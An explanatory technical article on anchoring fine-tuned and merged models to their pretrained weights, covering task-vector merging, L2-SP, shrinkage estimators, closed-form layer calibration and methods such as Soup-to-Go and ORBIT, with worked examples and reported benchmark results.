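# Anchoring fine-tuned and merged models to their pretrained weights

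## What does it mean to anchor a model to its base weights?

Anchoring means updating a neural network while keeping its weights close to a fixed reference. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The reference, or anchor, is a full set of values for those weights, very often the values they had before the update. The model with those earlier weights was trained on far more data than the update will use, and some of what it can do will never come up in the new data.

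Most current models get their abilities in stages. In pretraining, developers train a network on a large, broad dataset; a language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, they continue training the same weights on a smaller dataset suited to a narrower purpose, such as following instructions or writing code. The base model is the model before the update in question, and it may already have been fine-tuned. Someone who wants to improve a chat model's mathematics usually starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint (a saved set of weights already fine-tuned to follow instructions), so the update also puts the abilities from that earlier fine-tuning at risk.

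### Experts, task vectors and merging

Suppose one team fine-tunes a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned language model with about eight billion weights, on mathematics, and another team fine-tunes a copy on programming. Each fine-tuned copy is called an expert. Keeping every expert loaded takes a lot of memory and requires a way to choose which one answers each question, so the teams may want to combine them into one merged model.

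The simplest widely used recipe comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract the base weights from an expert's weights, number by number, and call the difference a task vector:

τ = W_expert − W_base

To merge, they add the task vectors together, scale the sum and put it back on top of the base. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes the same recipe with a separate scale s for each task:

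W_merged = W_base + s₁τ₁ + s₂τ₂ + …

Suppose that a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.70 in the mathematics expert and 0.40 in the coding expert. The task vectors have entries of +0.20 and −0.10 at that position. With both scales at 0.3, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.53. With a single task vector and a scale of 1, the formula returns the expert's weights.

As the example suggests, the merged weight matches neither expert and the two updates partly cancel, so it is a little surprising how well merging works. Ilharco and colleagues tested merging on CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to written labels. Merging two experts kept on average 98.9% of the separate experts' accuracy on their own tasks. The best merge of all eight experts kept 91.2%.

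Some of the loss can be recovered by adjusting the merged weights afterwards on a calibration set, a small sample of inputs from each task. *FEATCAL* (2026), a calibration method for merged models, uses 256 examples per task by default. It runs them through the merged model and the matching expert, then changes the merged weights so that each layer's output comes closer to the expert's. In the Llama example, a few hundred mathematics problems and a few hundred coding problems help set the values of billions of weights, but they cannot cover everything the instruction-tuned base could do.

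### Forgetting, and why task scores miss it

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the base model had before an update. Researchers have long known its severe form, called catastrophic forgetting, from training one network on a series of tasks, but fine-tuning on a single task can also cause forgetting.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight image tasks, including traffic signs, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. They also measured accuracy on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs that was not among the eight. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, average accuracy on the target tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. The size of the ImageNet loss varied between models. The other two versions lost 10.0 and 2.9 points, with the smallest loss on the largest model.

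The results on the target tasks alone would have looked like a large success. A task's test questions normally come from the same source as its training data, so the score measures only how the model handles that kind of input. Two models can give the same answers to all of those questions and behave quite differently on other inputs.

Merged language models have the same problem. *FEATCAL* merges Llama experts that all came from the same instruction-tuned base, scaling every task vector by 0.3. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises from 83.5% in the base to 85.6% in the merged model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, the score drops from 72.8% to about 45%. Averaged over six tests, the merged model scores 63.5% before any calibration, five points below the base. Someone who checked only GSM8K would conclude that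 merging improved the model. Adding more tests helps, but they can only detect losses in the abilities they measure.

### The penalty

Most anchoring methods try to limit this loss by adding one term to whatever the update was already minimising:

total cost = E(W) + λ‖W − W_anchor‖²

Here E(W) is the error on the data. In fine-tuning, it usually measures how improbable the model makes the correct answers. In calibration, it can be the squared gap between the merged model's layer outputs and the expert's. The second term adds up the squared difference between each weight and its anchor value. The anchor strength λ sets how much this sum counts relative to E(W).

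With a single weight the effect is easy to compute. Say that the anchor value is 0.50 and that the data error is (w − 0.70)², so that the data alone would put the weight at 0.70. The total cost is lowest at

w = (0.70 + 0.50λ) / (1 + λ)

This gives 0.68 when λ is 0.1, 0.60 when λ is 1 and 0.52 when λ is 10. A strong anchor therefore keeps the weight well short of the value that fits the data best, and the model may do worse on the task that motivated the update.

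Setting the anchor to zero turns the formula into weight decay, a standard technique that discourages large weights. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, objected to using weight decay in fine-tuning because it pulls the model towards zero and away from the pretrained weights, which developers start from because they are valuable. They proposed L2-SP, which instead penalizes the squared distance from the pretrained weights.

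The anchor is meant to protect abilities of the base model that the new data neither exercise nor test. If a change to the weights would barely affect the error on the new data, even a weak penalty can prevent most of that change. The hope is that keeping the weights close to their base values also preserves these abilities. But the penalty measures only distance, and a small change in a harmful direction could in principle do more damage than a large change in a harmless one. Testing the updated model on a given ability is therefore necessary to find out whether anchoring has preserved it.

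### Where the anchor can enter

During training, the penalty can be added to the loss, as in L2-SP, so that each step balances error on the data against distance from the anchor. A stricter variant sets a hard limit on that distance.

A merged model can also have its anchor in the calibration step. If each layer's inputs and target outputs are held fixed, the total cost is quadratic in that layer's weights and a formula gives the minimum directly, with no gradual training. The anchor can then be a mixture:

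W_anchor = ρW_merged + (1 − ρ)W_base

The anchor equals the base weights when the blend coefficient ρ is 0 and the merged weights when ρ is 1. *FEATCAL* includes the base weights because pretraining may have covered knowledge that a small calibration set does not.

The last option, interpolation, leaves training unchanged and takes a weighted average of the base and fine-tuned weights afterwards. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes interpolation as common in practice though perhaps less systematically studied. It mentions language models that regained their ability to follow instructions this way after fine-tuning on animal sounds or robotics.

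These options are more similar than they look. In the one-weight example, the penalty with λ = 1 puts the weight halfway between the anchor and the value that best fits the data, just as an equal average of the two would. Task arithmetic with a single expert and a scale of 0.3 is also an average, with 70% of the base in it. With many weights, the penalty and the average generally give different results. A plain average moves every weight back toward the base by the same fraction, whereas a penalty lets weights move furthest from the base where doing so most reduces the error on the data.

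### Before deep networks

Statisticians pulled estimates towards a chosen point long before anyone fine-tuned a neural network. In 1956 Charles Stein found a better way to estimate several unrelated averages at once than reporting each measured average unchanged. If there are at least three averages, and the measurements are independent with normally distributed errors, moving all the measurements some way towards a fixed point lowers the total expected squared error.

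Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, stress that the fixed point can be "any initial guess". Even a bad guess does not increase the expected total error, though the gain shrinks as the guess gets further from the truth. This is partly because the method uses the data to decide how strongly to pull the measurements toward the guess, and moves them only slightly if they lie far from it.

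In their best-known example, they used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat to predict each player's average for the rest of the 1970 season. The early averages alone had a total squared error of 17.56 (on a transformed scale). Stein's method, with the group mean as its fixed point, kept only about a fifth of each player's distance from that mean, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 3.8 in the one-weight formula. This reduced the total error to 5.01.

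The estimates for three players got worse, however. One was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He batted .400 early on and .346 afterwards, but the pull towards the group lowered his estimate to .290. The guarantee covers only the total error, and for a group of this size the expected error on a single player can reach 4.6 times that of the plain average. Similarly, a pull that helps a model's abilities on average may still harm one that somebody cares about.

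Later work moved from estimating averages to adapting trained models. In *Adaptation of Maximum Entropy Capitalizer*, Chelba and Acero worked on restoring capital letters to text that lacked them. They had trained a maximum-entropy model, a classifier that computes probabilities from a weighted sum of features, on 20 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. They wanted to adapt it to broadcast news, for which they had between 25,000 and 73,000 words of training text. The usual way to keep such a model from overfitting was to assume in advance that each weight follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Chelba and Acero instead centred each distribution on the newspaper model's value for that weight.

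Mathematically, this is the anchoring penalty with λ equal to 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the assumed distribution. The variance mattered more than any other setting they tuned. A very small variance left the newspaper model as it was, and a large one let it fit the adaptation text almost perfectly. They picked the value with the best accuracy on held-out text from the new source.

Chelba and Acero's test results are an early reason for caution about what an anchor protects. Adapting to CNN and public-radio transcripts cut the error rate on that kind of text from 2.2% to 1.4%, but raised it on ABC transcripts from 1.8% to 2.4%. Adapting to ABC text lowered the error rate on both. Both adapted models were pulled towards the newspaper model, but the pull did not prevent the first from losing accuracy on ABC transcripts, which are also broadcast news. Chelba and Acero had chosen the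 strength of the pull for accuracy on the new text, which may explain why it did not protect accuracy on other text.

Researchers in computer vision applied the idea to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In *Tabula Rasa* (2011), Aytar and Zisserman used a template learned for one kind of object, such as motorbikes, to regularise the training of a detector for another, such as bicycles. They aimed to train the new detector on fewer pictures, in the extreme case only one.

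Deep networks use nearly the same formula, but Li and colleagues point out that it acts on weights with a different function. In the earlier models, the features were fixed, and the anchor carried over a rule for classifying them. In a deep network, the anchored layers compute the features, and the final classification layer is often trained from scratch.

The starting point of training also matters for deep networks. Aytar and Zisserman's training problems are convex, so in principle training reaches the same minimum objective value wherever it starts, but this is not true of deep networks. Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which Grachten and Chacón kept the penalty on distance from the pretrained weights but restarted the network from random values, and concluded that the result behaved much like training from scratch. Penalizing distance from the base weights may therefore do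 little for a deep network unless training also starts from those weights.

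## Why does the anchor decide what the calibration data leave open?

The result of anchoring a deep network depends partly on where training starts. But for a single linear layer with fixed inputs, one formula gives the best weights and shows how much of the result comes from the data and how much from the anchor.

A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and outputs the list Wx. Transformers, the networks behind most current language and image models, keep most of their weights in layers of this kind. To calibrate such a layer with an anchor, a developer records the inputs that reach it and looks for the weights that minimise

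average of ‖Wx − W_expert x‖² + λ‖W − W_anchor‖²

where the average runs over the recorded inputs. *FEATCAL* solves a version with several experts, and computes each expert's outputs from slightly different inputs, but the anchor enters in the same way.

### The formula for one layer

The recorded inputs affect this cost only through the input second-moment matrix G, which is the average of xxᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of x. At the minimum, the derivative of the cost with respect to W is zero:

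(W − W_expert)G + λ(W − W_anchor) = 0

Collecting the terms in W gives the solution, where I is the identity matrix:

W = (W_expert G + λW_anchor)(G + λI)⁻¹

Statisticians call this ridge regression with a nonzero target. Ordinary ridge regression has a target of zero.

The formula is easier to read one direction at a time. A direction u is a particular mixture of the layer's inputs, written as a list of numbers with length one. Every second-moment matrix has a full set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, for which Gu is simply u multiplied by a number g. That number is the average squared size of the calibration inputs along u, so it measures how strongly the data excite the direction. Applying the solution to an eigenvector gives

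Wu = g/(g + λ) · W_expert u + λ/(g + λ) · W_anchor u

The layer's response along u is therefore a weighted average of the expert's response and the anchor's. With λ = 1, the expert's weight is 90% where g is 9, 50% where g is 1, and about 9% where g is 0.1. Where g is 0, the anchor's weight is 100%, however small λ is. A direction with g = 0 is uncovered in the strict sense, and one with g far below λ behaves almost the same way.

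A set of n inputs can cover at most n directions, so if a layer has more input directions than recorded inputs, some directions are uncovered. Language models produce an input for every token (a word or part of a word), so a few hundred problems can easily yield more inputs than the layer has directions. But if those inputs are very similar, g is still tiny in many directions.

### A worked example

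Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, so its weights are a pair of numbers. The base weights are (1, 1), the expert's are (3, 5), and the calibration inputs are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Then G is the diagonal matrix diag(4, 0), and its eigenvectors are the two input axes. To match the expert on these inputs, the first weight must be 3, but the second can be anything. Weights of (3, 5), (3, 1) and (3, −100) all match it perfectly.

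With λ = 1 and the base as the anchor, the first weight becomes (4 × 3 + 1 × 1)/5 = 2.6. With an anchor of zero, it becomes (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/5 = 2.4. The second weight takes the anchor's value.

| Layer | Weights | Output on (2, 0), which is in the data | Output on (0, 1), which is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Expert | (3, 5) | 6 | 5 |
| Calibrated with base anchor | (2.6, 1) | 5.2 | 1 |
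| Calibrated with zero anchor | (2.4, 0) | 4.8 | 0 |

The two calibrated layers give fairly similar outputs on the calibration inputs, but on (0, 1) the first gives the same output as the base and the second outputs zero. Lowering λ does not remove this difference. As λ approaches zero, the solutions approach (3, 1) and (3, 0), which match the expert equally well on the calibration data but still give different outputs on (0, 1).

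*Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) interprets the formula in two ways. The first is as a correction to the anchor's predictions. The base already outputs 2 where the expert outputs 6, so the penalised fit only has to account for the gap of 4, and it adds 1.6 to the first weight. The second is Bayesian and matches what Chelba and Acero assumed for their capitalizer: the anchor is the best guess before seeing any data, and the estimate stays at the anchor where the data contain no information.

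### What happens without a penalty

If λ is zero, G + λI has no inverse in the example, and the second weight is undetermined. The usual remedy is to replace the inverse with the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest of the solutions that fit equally well, here (3, 0). A developer who omits the penalty and uses the pseudoinverse has in effect chosen an anchor of zero.

*Towards Minimizing Feature Drift in Model Merging* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this matters for real models, using experts that share a pretrained CLIP model as their base. It compares two formulas that minimise the same error on the same example images. One solves for the merged weights directly, as the earlier method RegMean does. The other solves for a merged task vector and adds it to the base. Both use the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest solution. In directions the images don't cover, the first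 formula therefore sets the weights to zero, while the second sets the change to zero and so keeps the base weights.

When Sun and colleagues merged eight experts with the direct formula, accuracy fell substantially as they reduced the number of example images. They split the loss into a part from merging the task vectors and a part from altering the pretrained weights, and found that most of it came from altering the pretrained weights. They write that methods using the direct formula typically need many examples, such as 1,600 per task, whereas their own method's accuracy levels off at about 16. On the larger of the two CLIP versions they tested, their method averaged 90.5% over the eight tasks and RegMean 83.7%. The anchor may not explain that whole gap, because their method also adjusts some weights that RegMean leaves alone and scales up the merged task vector. The breakdown of the loss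 is better evidence for the anchor's effect, and it also shows that uncovered directions matter for the experts' own tasks, since the test images came from those tasks.

With several experts, the data from different tasks can also pull the weights along one direction toward different values. Sun and colleagues work out the two extreme cases. If the tasks' inputs lie in perpendicular directions, one layer can match every expert exactly. If they all lie along the same directions, the best solution is an average of the experts, weighted by how strong each task's inputs are along each direction. Neither kind of anchor does much to settle this conflict, because g is large along those directions.

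### The matching result for a whole network

Li and colleagues derive the same kind of average for their L2-SP penalty. In place of G they use the Hessian of the task loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which records how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction. Suppose that w* is the set of weights that minimises the task loss alone, w⁰ is the pretrained set, and the penalty is (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖². Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature h, the solution is

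w = h/(h + α) · w* + α/(h + α) · w⁰

For one linear layer with squared error, the curvature h is 2g and α is 2λ, so the two formulas agree exactly.

For a deep network the result is only approximate. Li and colleagues replace the task loss with a quadratic function that has the same curvature as the real loss at its minimum, w*, and they call their assumptions "(highly) simplifying". If the penalty holds the weights far from w*, the real loss may curve differently there, and a direction that is flat at w* can be steep further away.

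In a single layer, a flat direction is a kind of input that the data lack, but in a whole network it can also be a set of changes to several layers that cancel out. For example, doubling the weights of one linear layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged, so preventing this change protects no knowledge. Anchoring is meant to protect the weights in other flat directions, where they may determine how the model handles text or pictures that the fine-tuning data never include.

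### Gradient descent as an implicit anchor

Even without a penalty, plain gradient descent leaves a linear layer unchanged in directions the calibration data don't cover. For one input x, the gradient of the squared error is 2(W − W_expert)xxᵀ, so every row of the update is a multiple of x. In the example, each update is a multiple of (2, 0), so the second weight never changes. Training ends at (3, 1) when it starts from the base and at (3, 0) when it starts from zero. The starting point has the same effect as an anchor with a vanishingly small λ.

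Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, state the general result, which they credit to earlier work. When gradient descent trains a linear model with more weights than training examples until it fits the examples perfectly, the final weights equal the target weights in the directions that the examples span and the base weights in all the others. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes ordinary fine-tuning as implicitly finding solutions near the pretrained model, and adds a squared-distance penalty to make this explicit.

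Stopping early extends this protection to weakly covered directions. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step closes 8% of the gap to the expert where g is 4, but only 0.08% where g is 0.04. After 50 steps, training has closed about 98% of the first gap and 4% of the second. Training for long enough closes both gaps, but a penalty with λ = 1 would keep the second only about 4% closed no matter how long training lasts.

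The result for gradient descent does not hold for every optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for large models, rescales the update to each weight separately. If the only training input is (2, 1), plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to (2, 1), but Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount. Part of that step is therefore perpendicular to the input, in a direction the data do not cover.

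### When an explicit anchor adds something

A closed formula has no starting point, so it refers to the base model only if someone includes the base explicitly. But an explicit anchor is not necessarily better than gradient descent. In *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) merge experts without data, computing the merged task vector either with a closed formula that includes a penalty or with 300 steps of Adam starting from the sum of the task vectors. The formula was sensitive to the penalty's strength and usually gave lower accuracy than Adam. They attribute this to the implicit regularisation of gradient methods. But the penalty pulls the solution toward the individual experts' task vectors, while Adam starts from their sum, so the two methods differ in their reference point as well as their solver.

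Weight decay is another reason to add an anchor. Gradient descent alone leaves the weights unchanged in directions the data do not cover, but weight decay pulls them toward zero, with no gradient from the data to counteract it. Given enough time, the second weight in the example would fall from 1 to 0. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 remove only about 0.1% of the weight, but the same number of steps at a learning rate of 0.01, which is in the range that Li and colleagues used for image networks, removes about 63%.

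Merging creates a different problem, since the merged weights already contain changes from every expert. Cheng and colleagues show that each row of a linear layer's task vector is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs the expert saw in fine-tuning. This follows from the form of the gradient, provided that the layer's inputs stay much the same during training. In most layers of a CLIP model, they found that the direction of these inputs changed by less than 0.4 on a scale where 0 means no change. A value of 0.4 would be an angle of about 53 degrees, so the approximation can be quite loose. It still suggests that an expert's changes extend to every direction its full training set covered, which may be many more than a few hundred calibration examples cover.

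In the example, adding 0.3 of the expert's task vector to the base gives merged weights of (1.6, 2.2). Gradient descent on the calibration inputs, starting from those weights, ends at (3, 2.2). The calibration inputs don't cover the second direction, so the second weight keeps its merged value rather than returning to the base's. With an explicit anchor, a developer can start from the merged model but choose the base, the merged model or a mixture of the two as the reference.

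Another option is to edit the task vectors before merging. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) removes from each task vector the components that lie in the main update directions of the other tasks. Its merged model averages 89.45% on eight image tasks, 11.88 points above the best training-free method that combines task vectors weight by weight. The method reduces conflicts between experts, but these scores do not measure whether the merged model keeps abilities outside the eight tasks.

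### Where the argument is weaker

The base's knowledge also depends on directions that the calibration data cover. Suppose that another of the base's abilities depends on the input (1, 1). The base outputs 2 and the base-anchored layer outputs 3.6, because the first weight has moved most of the way to the expert's. The zero-anchored layer outputs 2.4, which is closer only because its two weight changes partly cancel. In a direction with g = 4 and λ = 1, the anchor supplies only a fifth of the response, so an ability that shares this direction with the calibration tasks gets little protection. Such overlap is probably common in language models, because mathematics problems and ordinary instructions share many words.

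A second difficulty is that G describes only one layer, and earlier layers determine which inputs reach it. *FEATCAL* separates the difference between a merged model and an expert at a given layer into the part that arises because the layer treats the same input differently and the part that arises because its input has already changed. The same split applies to an updated model and its base. Even if a layer responds to a direction exactly as the base did, a sentence that used to activate that direction may now activate another. *FEATCAL* calibrates the layers in order and records fresh inputs after each one, so G stays accurate for the calibration tasks, but it records no inputs for sentences outside the calibration set.

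Two studies of simple networks show that this can undo the protection that gradient descent gives. Shachaf and colleagues analyse deep linear networks, in which several linear layers follow one another. They assume that the layers had balanced weights before pretraining (in practice, very small ones) and that fine-tuning fits the data perfectly. Gradient descent then rescales the base model's response in uncovered directions. In the example, their formula gives a second weight of about 1.54 for two layers and 3 in the limit of infinitely many, although no training input involved that weight. The change would help if the true target were (3, 3), which the infinitely deep network would reach exactly, while a single layer would stay at (3, 1).

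Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, studied fine-tuning a pretrained network with a new, randomly initialised final layer. In their two-layer linear version, fine-tuning changes the pretrained layer's features for the training inputs, but not its response to input directions that the training data do not cover. The final layer adapts to the changed features and then handles the unchanged ones badly. They also compared full fine-tuning with training only the final layer, using deep image networks on ten datasets. On data like the training set, full fine-tuning had the higher average accuracy, 85% against 83%, but on data from a different distribution it had the lower, 59% against 66%.

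Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training the final layer first and then the whole network changed the features 10 to 100 times less and gave 10 points higher accuracy on the shifted data. The effect may be weaker in a language model that keeps its original output layer, since that layer has less to learn. An explicit anchor would limit changes to the later layers as well as the earlier ones, though a new layer has no base weights to return to.

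Finally, an uncovered input may belong to the expert's task. Suppose (0, 1) stands for a kind of mathematics problem that the calibration sample missed. The correct output is then the expert's 5, and the base anchor's output of 1 is wrong. Shachaf and colleagues show that for a linear model this is the only error left after fine-tuning. It depends only on how the target differs from the base in the uncovered directions and how often new inputs have a component in those directions. Keeping the base there is a good choice unless the expert learned something important in those directions.

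The calibration data cannot show which of these is true. Sun and colleagues found that keeping the base weights worked much better than letting them fall to zero, but their comparison did not include keeping the expert's changes. *FEATCAL*'s settings suggest that those changes can be worth keeping. For its main CLIP results, it uses an anchor beyond the merged weights, on the side away from the base, and it measures accuracy only on the experts' own tasks.

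## How much base knowledge does anchoring save during fine-tuning?

No exact formula gives the amount of base knowledge an anchor preserves in a deep network, so researchers have to fine-tune with and without the anchor and test both the old abilities and the new one. Li and colleagues did this for image networks in 2018 with their L2-SP penalty. Recent experiments on language models use other methods to stay close to the base weights. Several also suggest that a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, can preserve much of the same knowledge.

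### L2-SP against ordinary weight decay

Because a new task's final layer has no pretrained weights to return to, L2-SP has two terms:

(α/2)‖w_shared − w⁰_shared‖² + (β/2)‖w_new‖²

The first term pulls the pretrained layers toward their pretrained values w⁰. The second is ordinary weight decay on the new layer.

Li and colleagues tested the penalty on ResNet-101, an image classifier. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet or on Places 365, a collection of scene photographs, and fine-tuned them on indoor scenes, dog breeds and everyday objects. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks with weight decay on every layer. They used cross-validation to choose the penalty strengths that did best on held-out images from the new task.

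| New task (training images per class) | New-task accuracy, weight decay | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Points lost on original task, weight decay | Points lost on original task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 (80) | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 (100) | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Caltech 256 (30) | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256 (60) | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

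Compared with weight decay, L2-SP prevented between two-thirds and four-fifths of the accuracy loss on the original task and also raised accuracy on the new one. After fine-tuning on indoor scenes, for example, accuracy on Places 365 fell from 54.7% to 30.6% with weight decay, but only to 49.4% with L2-SP. The gain on the new task was smaller when there was more training data. On Caltech 256, doubling the number of training images cut it from 2.0 points to 1.1.

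Li and colleagues measured the loss on the original task by putting the original final layer back on the fine-tuned network without retraining that layer. This tests whether the fine-tuned features still suit the old classifier, so a network that kept most of the information it needs to recognise scenes but encoded it differently would score badly. L2-SP kept the encoding similar. In the first layers, the fine-tuned network's activations tracked those of the pretrained one almost perfectly, and even in the deepest layers the pretrained activations explained around 60% of the variance.

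The comparison also somewhat overstates the anchor's benefit, because weight decay can itself cause forgetting. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes networks that learned a whole image and were then fine-tuned on only part of it. Adding weight decay during fine-tuning increased forgetting, probably because the easiest way to shrink the weights is to degrade the part of the image missing from the new data. Some of L2-SP's advantage may therefore come from removing the pull toward zero. Li and colleagues did not report source accuracy after fine-tuning with no penalty.

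### Averaging on a fixed schedule

A penalty uses the anchor weights at every training step, so a second copy of the model must stay in memory. *Soup to Go* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs less memory, which later work calls Soup-to-Go. It trains normally for a fixed number of steps, replaces the current weights with the average of the current weights and the anchor, then continues training. It also averages once at the end.

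Averaging is closely related to the penalty. With learning rate η and a penalty of λ‖θ − θ_anchor‖², one step of gradient descent gives

θ_new = (1 − 2ηλ)θ + 2ηλθ_anchor − η × (gradient of the task loss)

Each step therefore mixes in a small fraction, 2ηλ, of the anchor. Averaging with the anchor after every step, at a weight of 2ηλ, would give exactly the same update if the learning rate were adjusted slightly. Soup-to-Go averages only a few times, usually giving the anchor a weight of one half.

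In their language experiments, Kleiman and colleagues mostly anchored to a model they had already fine-tuned, not to the raw pretrained weights. They trained the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B on mathematics, then on law with the mathematics model as the anchor. The table shows its accuracy on GSM8K and on CaseHOLD, a set of questions about court decisions.

| Averages during law training | Distance from mathematics model | GSM8K | CaseHOLD |
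|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 0% | 76% |
| 1, at the end | 45.5 | 4.8% | 74% |
| 2 | 35.4 | 13% | 69% |
| 4 | 24.2 | 31% | 67% |
| 10 | 10.9 | 36% | 59% |

The mathematics model had scored 38% on GSM8K and 19% on CaseHOLD. Four averages thus kept most of its mathematics performance but gave up nine points in law. Mixing 10% of the old mathematics data into the law training did about equally well, scoring 33% on GSM8K and 72% on CaseHOLD, but required access to that data.

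The loss on the new task varied a lot between models and tasks. With four averages, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 35 of its 60 points in mathematics and lost nothing on CaseHOLD. Llama 2 7B kept all of its mathematics, but its score fell from 64% to 53% on CaseHOLD and from 86% to 13% on a test about terms of service, the same as before any fine-tuning. The terms-of-service test seems erratic, since a model trained on both subjects together reached only 27% on it. When Pythia learned programming after mathematics, four averages kept 35% on GSM8K but cut its score on a programming test from 13% to about 4%.

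Averaging too early can also stop a model from learning. On a sequence of 20 food-recognition tasks, Kleiman and colleagues got their best results by averaging only after 98% of each task's training and again at the end. The model needed a large share of the training steps to learn each task, and averaging earlier interrupted that learning.

### A limit on distance

Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, faced much more severe forgetting. They wanted a language model to recommend products without losing its ability to handle ordinary text. They started with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma3-1B, a Google model with about a billion weights. They gave each product an ID made of four new tokens, then used Amazon reviews from three categories to train the model to generate the ID of a customer's next purchase from the IDs of past ones.

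Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed the model's text abilities. Its average score on eight text benchmarks fell from 35.7 to about 15.5, roughly what guessing would give. It scored zero on three benchmarks that require it to write out an answer. Nearly all of this loss happened in the first 2,000 of 50,000 steps, while the learning rate was still rising toward its peak of 0.02. Verma and colleagues also tried averaging the base and fine-tuned weights once after training, but this did not recover the text abilities and the fine-tuned ability together.

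Their method, ORBIT, checks the distance from the base weights after every step. If the distance is over a set limit, it replaces the current weights with the average of the current and base weights, and repeats this if necessary. They tried two measures of distance:

- L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the weights. One average always halves it.
- Sign dissimilarity is the share of weights that have changed from positive to negative or the reverse. To compute it, the trainer needs to store only one bit per base weight.

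Averaging a fine-tuned weight with its base value may not restore its original sign. If a weight was 0.02 in the base and is now −0.01, the average is 0.005, which restores the sign. If it is now −0.05, the average is −0.015, and it must be averaged with the base value again to become positive. Verma and colleagues prove that enough repetitions always restore every sign, though in their experiments one average was always sufficient. The measure misses some large changes, such as a weight going from 0.02 to 2, because the sign stays the same.

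In most of their experiments, at most 0.7% or 0.75% of the weights could change sign. Each cell below gives the average text score, followed by the percentage of cases in which the model's top ten suggestions included the customer's next product.

| Method | Sports and Outdoors | Toys and Games | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 | 35.7 / 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 / 3.76 | 15.6 / 6.57 | 15.7 / 6.06 |
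| L2 penalty toward the base | 15.8 / 3.53 | 15.7 / 6.09 | 15.8 / 5.49 |
| Soup-to-Go, every 2,000 steps | 30.3 / 2.15 | 28.6 / 4.36 | 26.4 / 3.64 |
| ORBIT, 0.7% limit | 28.9 / 2.42 | 31.0 / 4.40 | 30.5 / 3.90 |
| ORBIT, 0.75% limit | 29.0 / 2.58 | 30.9 / 4.55 | 25.3 / 4.37 |

On Sports and Outdoors, ORBIT with the looser limit kept about two-thirds of the text ability that ordinary fine-tuning lost, and reached about two-thirds of ordinary fine-tuning's recommendation score. Overall, it did slightly better than Soup-to-Go. On a four-billion-weight version of Gemma3, the two methods were nearly equal, with text scores of 47.9 and 48.1 (the base scored 57.0) and recommendation scores of 2.58 and 2.54.

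The L2 penalty preserved almost no base knowledge, but it was probably too weak to test the method fairly. At its strength of 0.0001, plain gradient descent would remove at most four millionths of the distance from the pretrained weights per step at the peak learning rate, and less than a tenth of it over the whole run. Averaging the fine-tuned and pretrained weights once removes half of it. Verma and colleagues used Adafactor, an optimiser that rescales the gradients, so the actual pull may have been different. Either way, the result does not show that a stronger penalty would have failed.

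ORBIT and Soup-to-Go also used a lower learning rate, a constant 0.001, which is a twentieth of the peak rate for the other runs. This could explain some of the text ability they kept. Verma and colleagues do not report a run at 0.001 without averaging, but they report a similar one, in which ORBIT had a very loose limit, an L2 distance of 500. It ended with a text score of 15.8, so the lower rate was not enough to protect the text abilities, and most of the protection must have come from the averaging. That run's recommendation score was 2.58, the same as with the 0.75% sign limit, so the tighter limit may have reduced recommendation performance very little.

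Verma and colleagues prefer sign dissimilarity to L2 distance, but their evidence is thin. With an L2 limit of 50, the model kept all of its text ability but had a recommendation score of only 1.26, while a limit of 500 made it lose its text ability completely. They report no results for limits between these, which might offer a good compromise.

### How the three mechanisms differ

The earlier linear layer, with one strongly excited direction (g = 4) and one weakly excited direction (g = 0.04), shows why averaging repeatedly can work better than averaging once. The learning rate is again 0.01, and a perfect fit to the data requires moving the same distance from the base in both directions. The table shows how much of that distance is covered in each direction, where "long training" means 5,000 steps.

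| Method | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long training, no anchor | 100% | 98% |
| Long training, one average at the end | 50% | 49% |
| Average every 50 steps, just before an average | 99% | 8% |
| Average every 50 steps, just after an average | 50% | 4% |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 80% | 4% |

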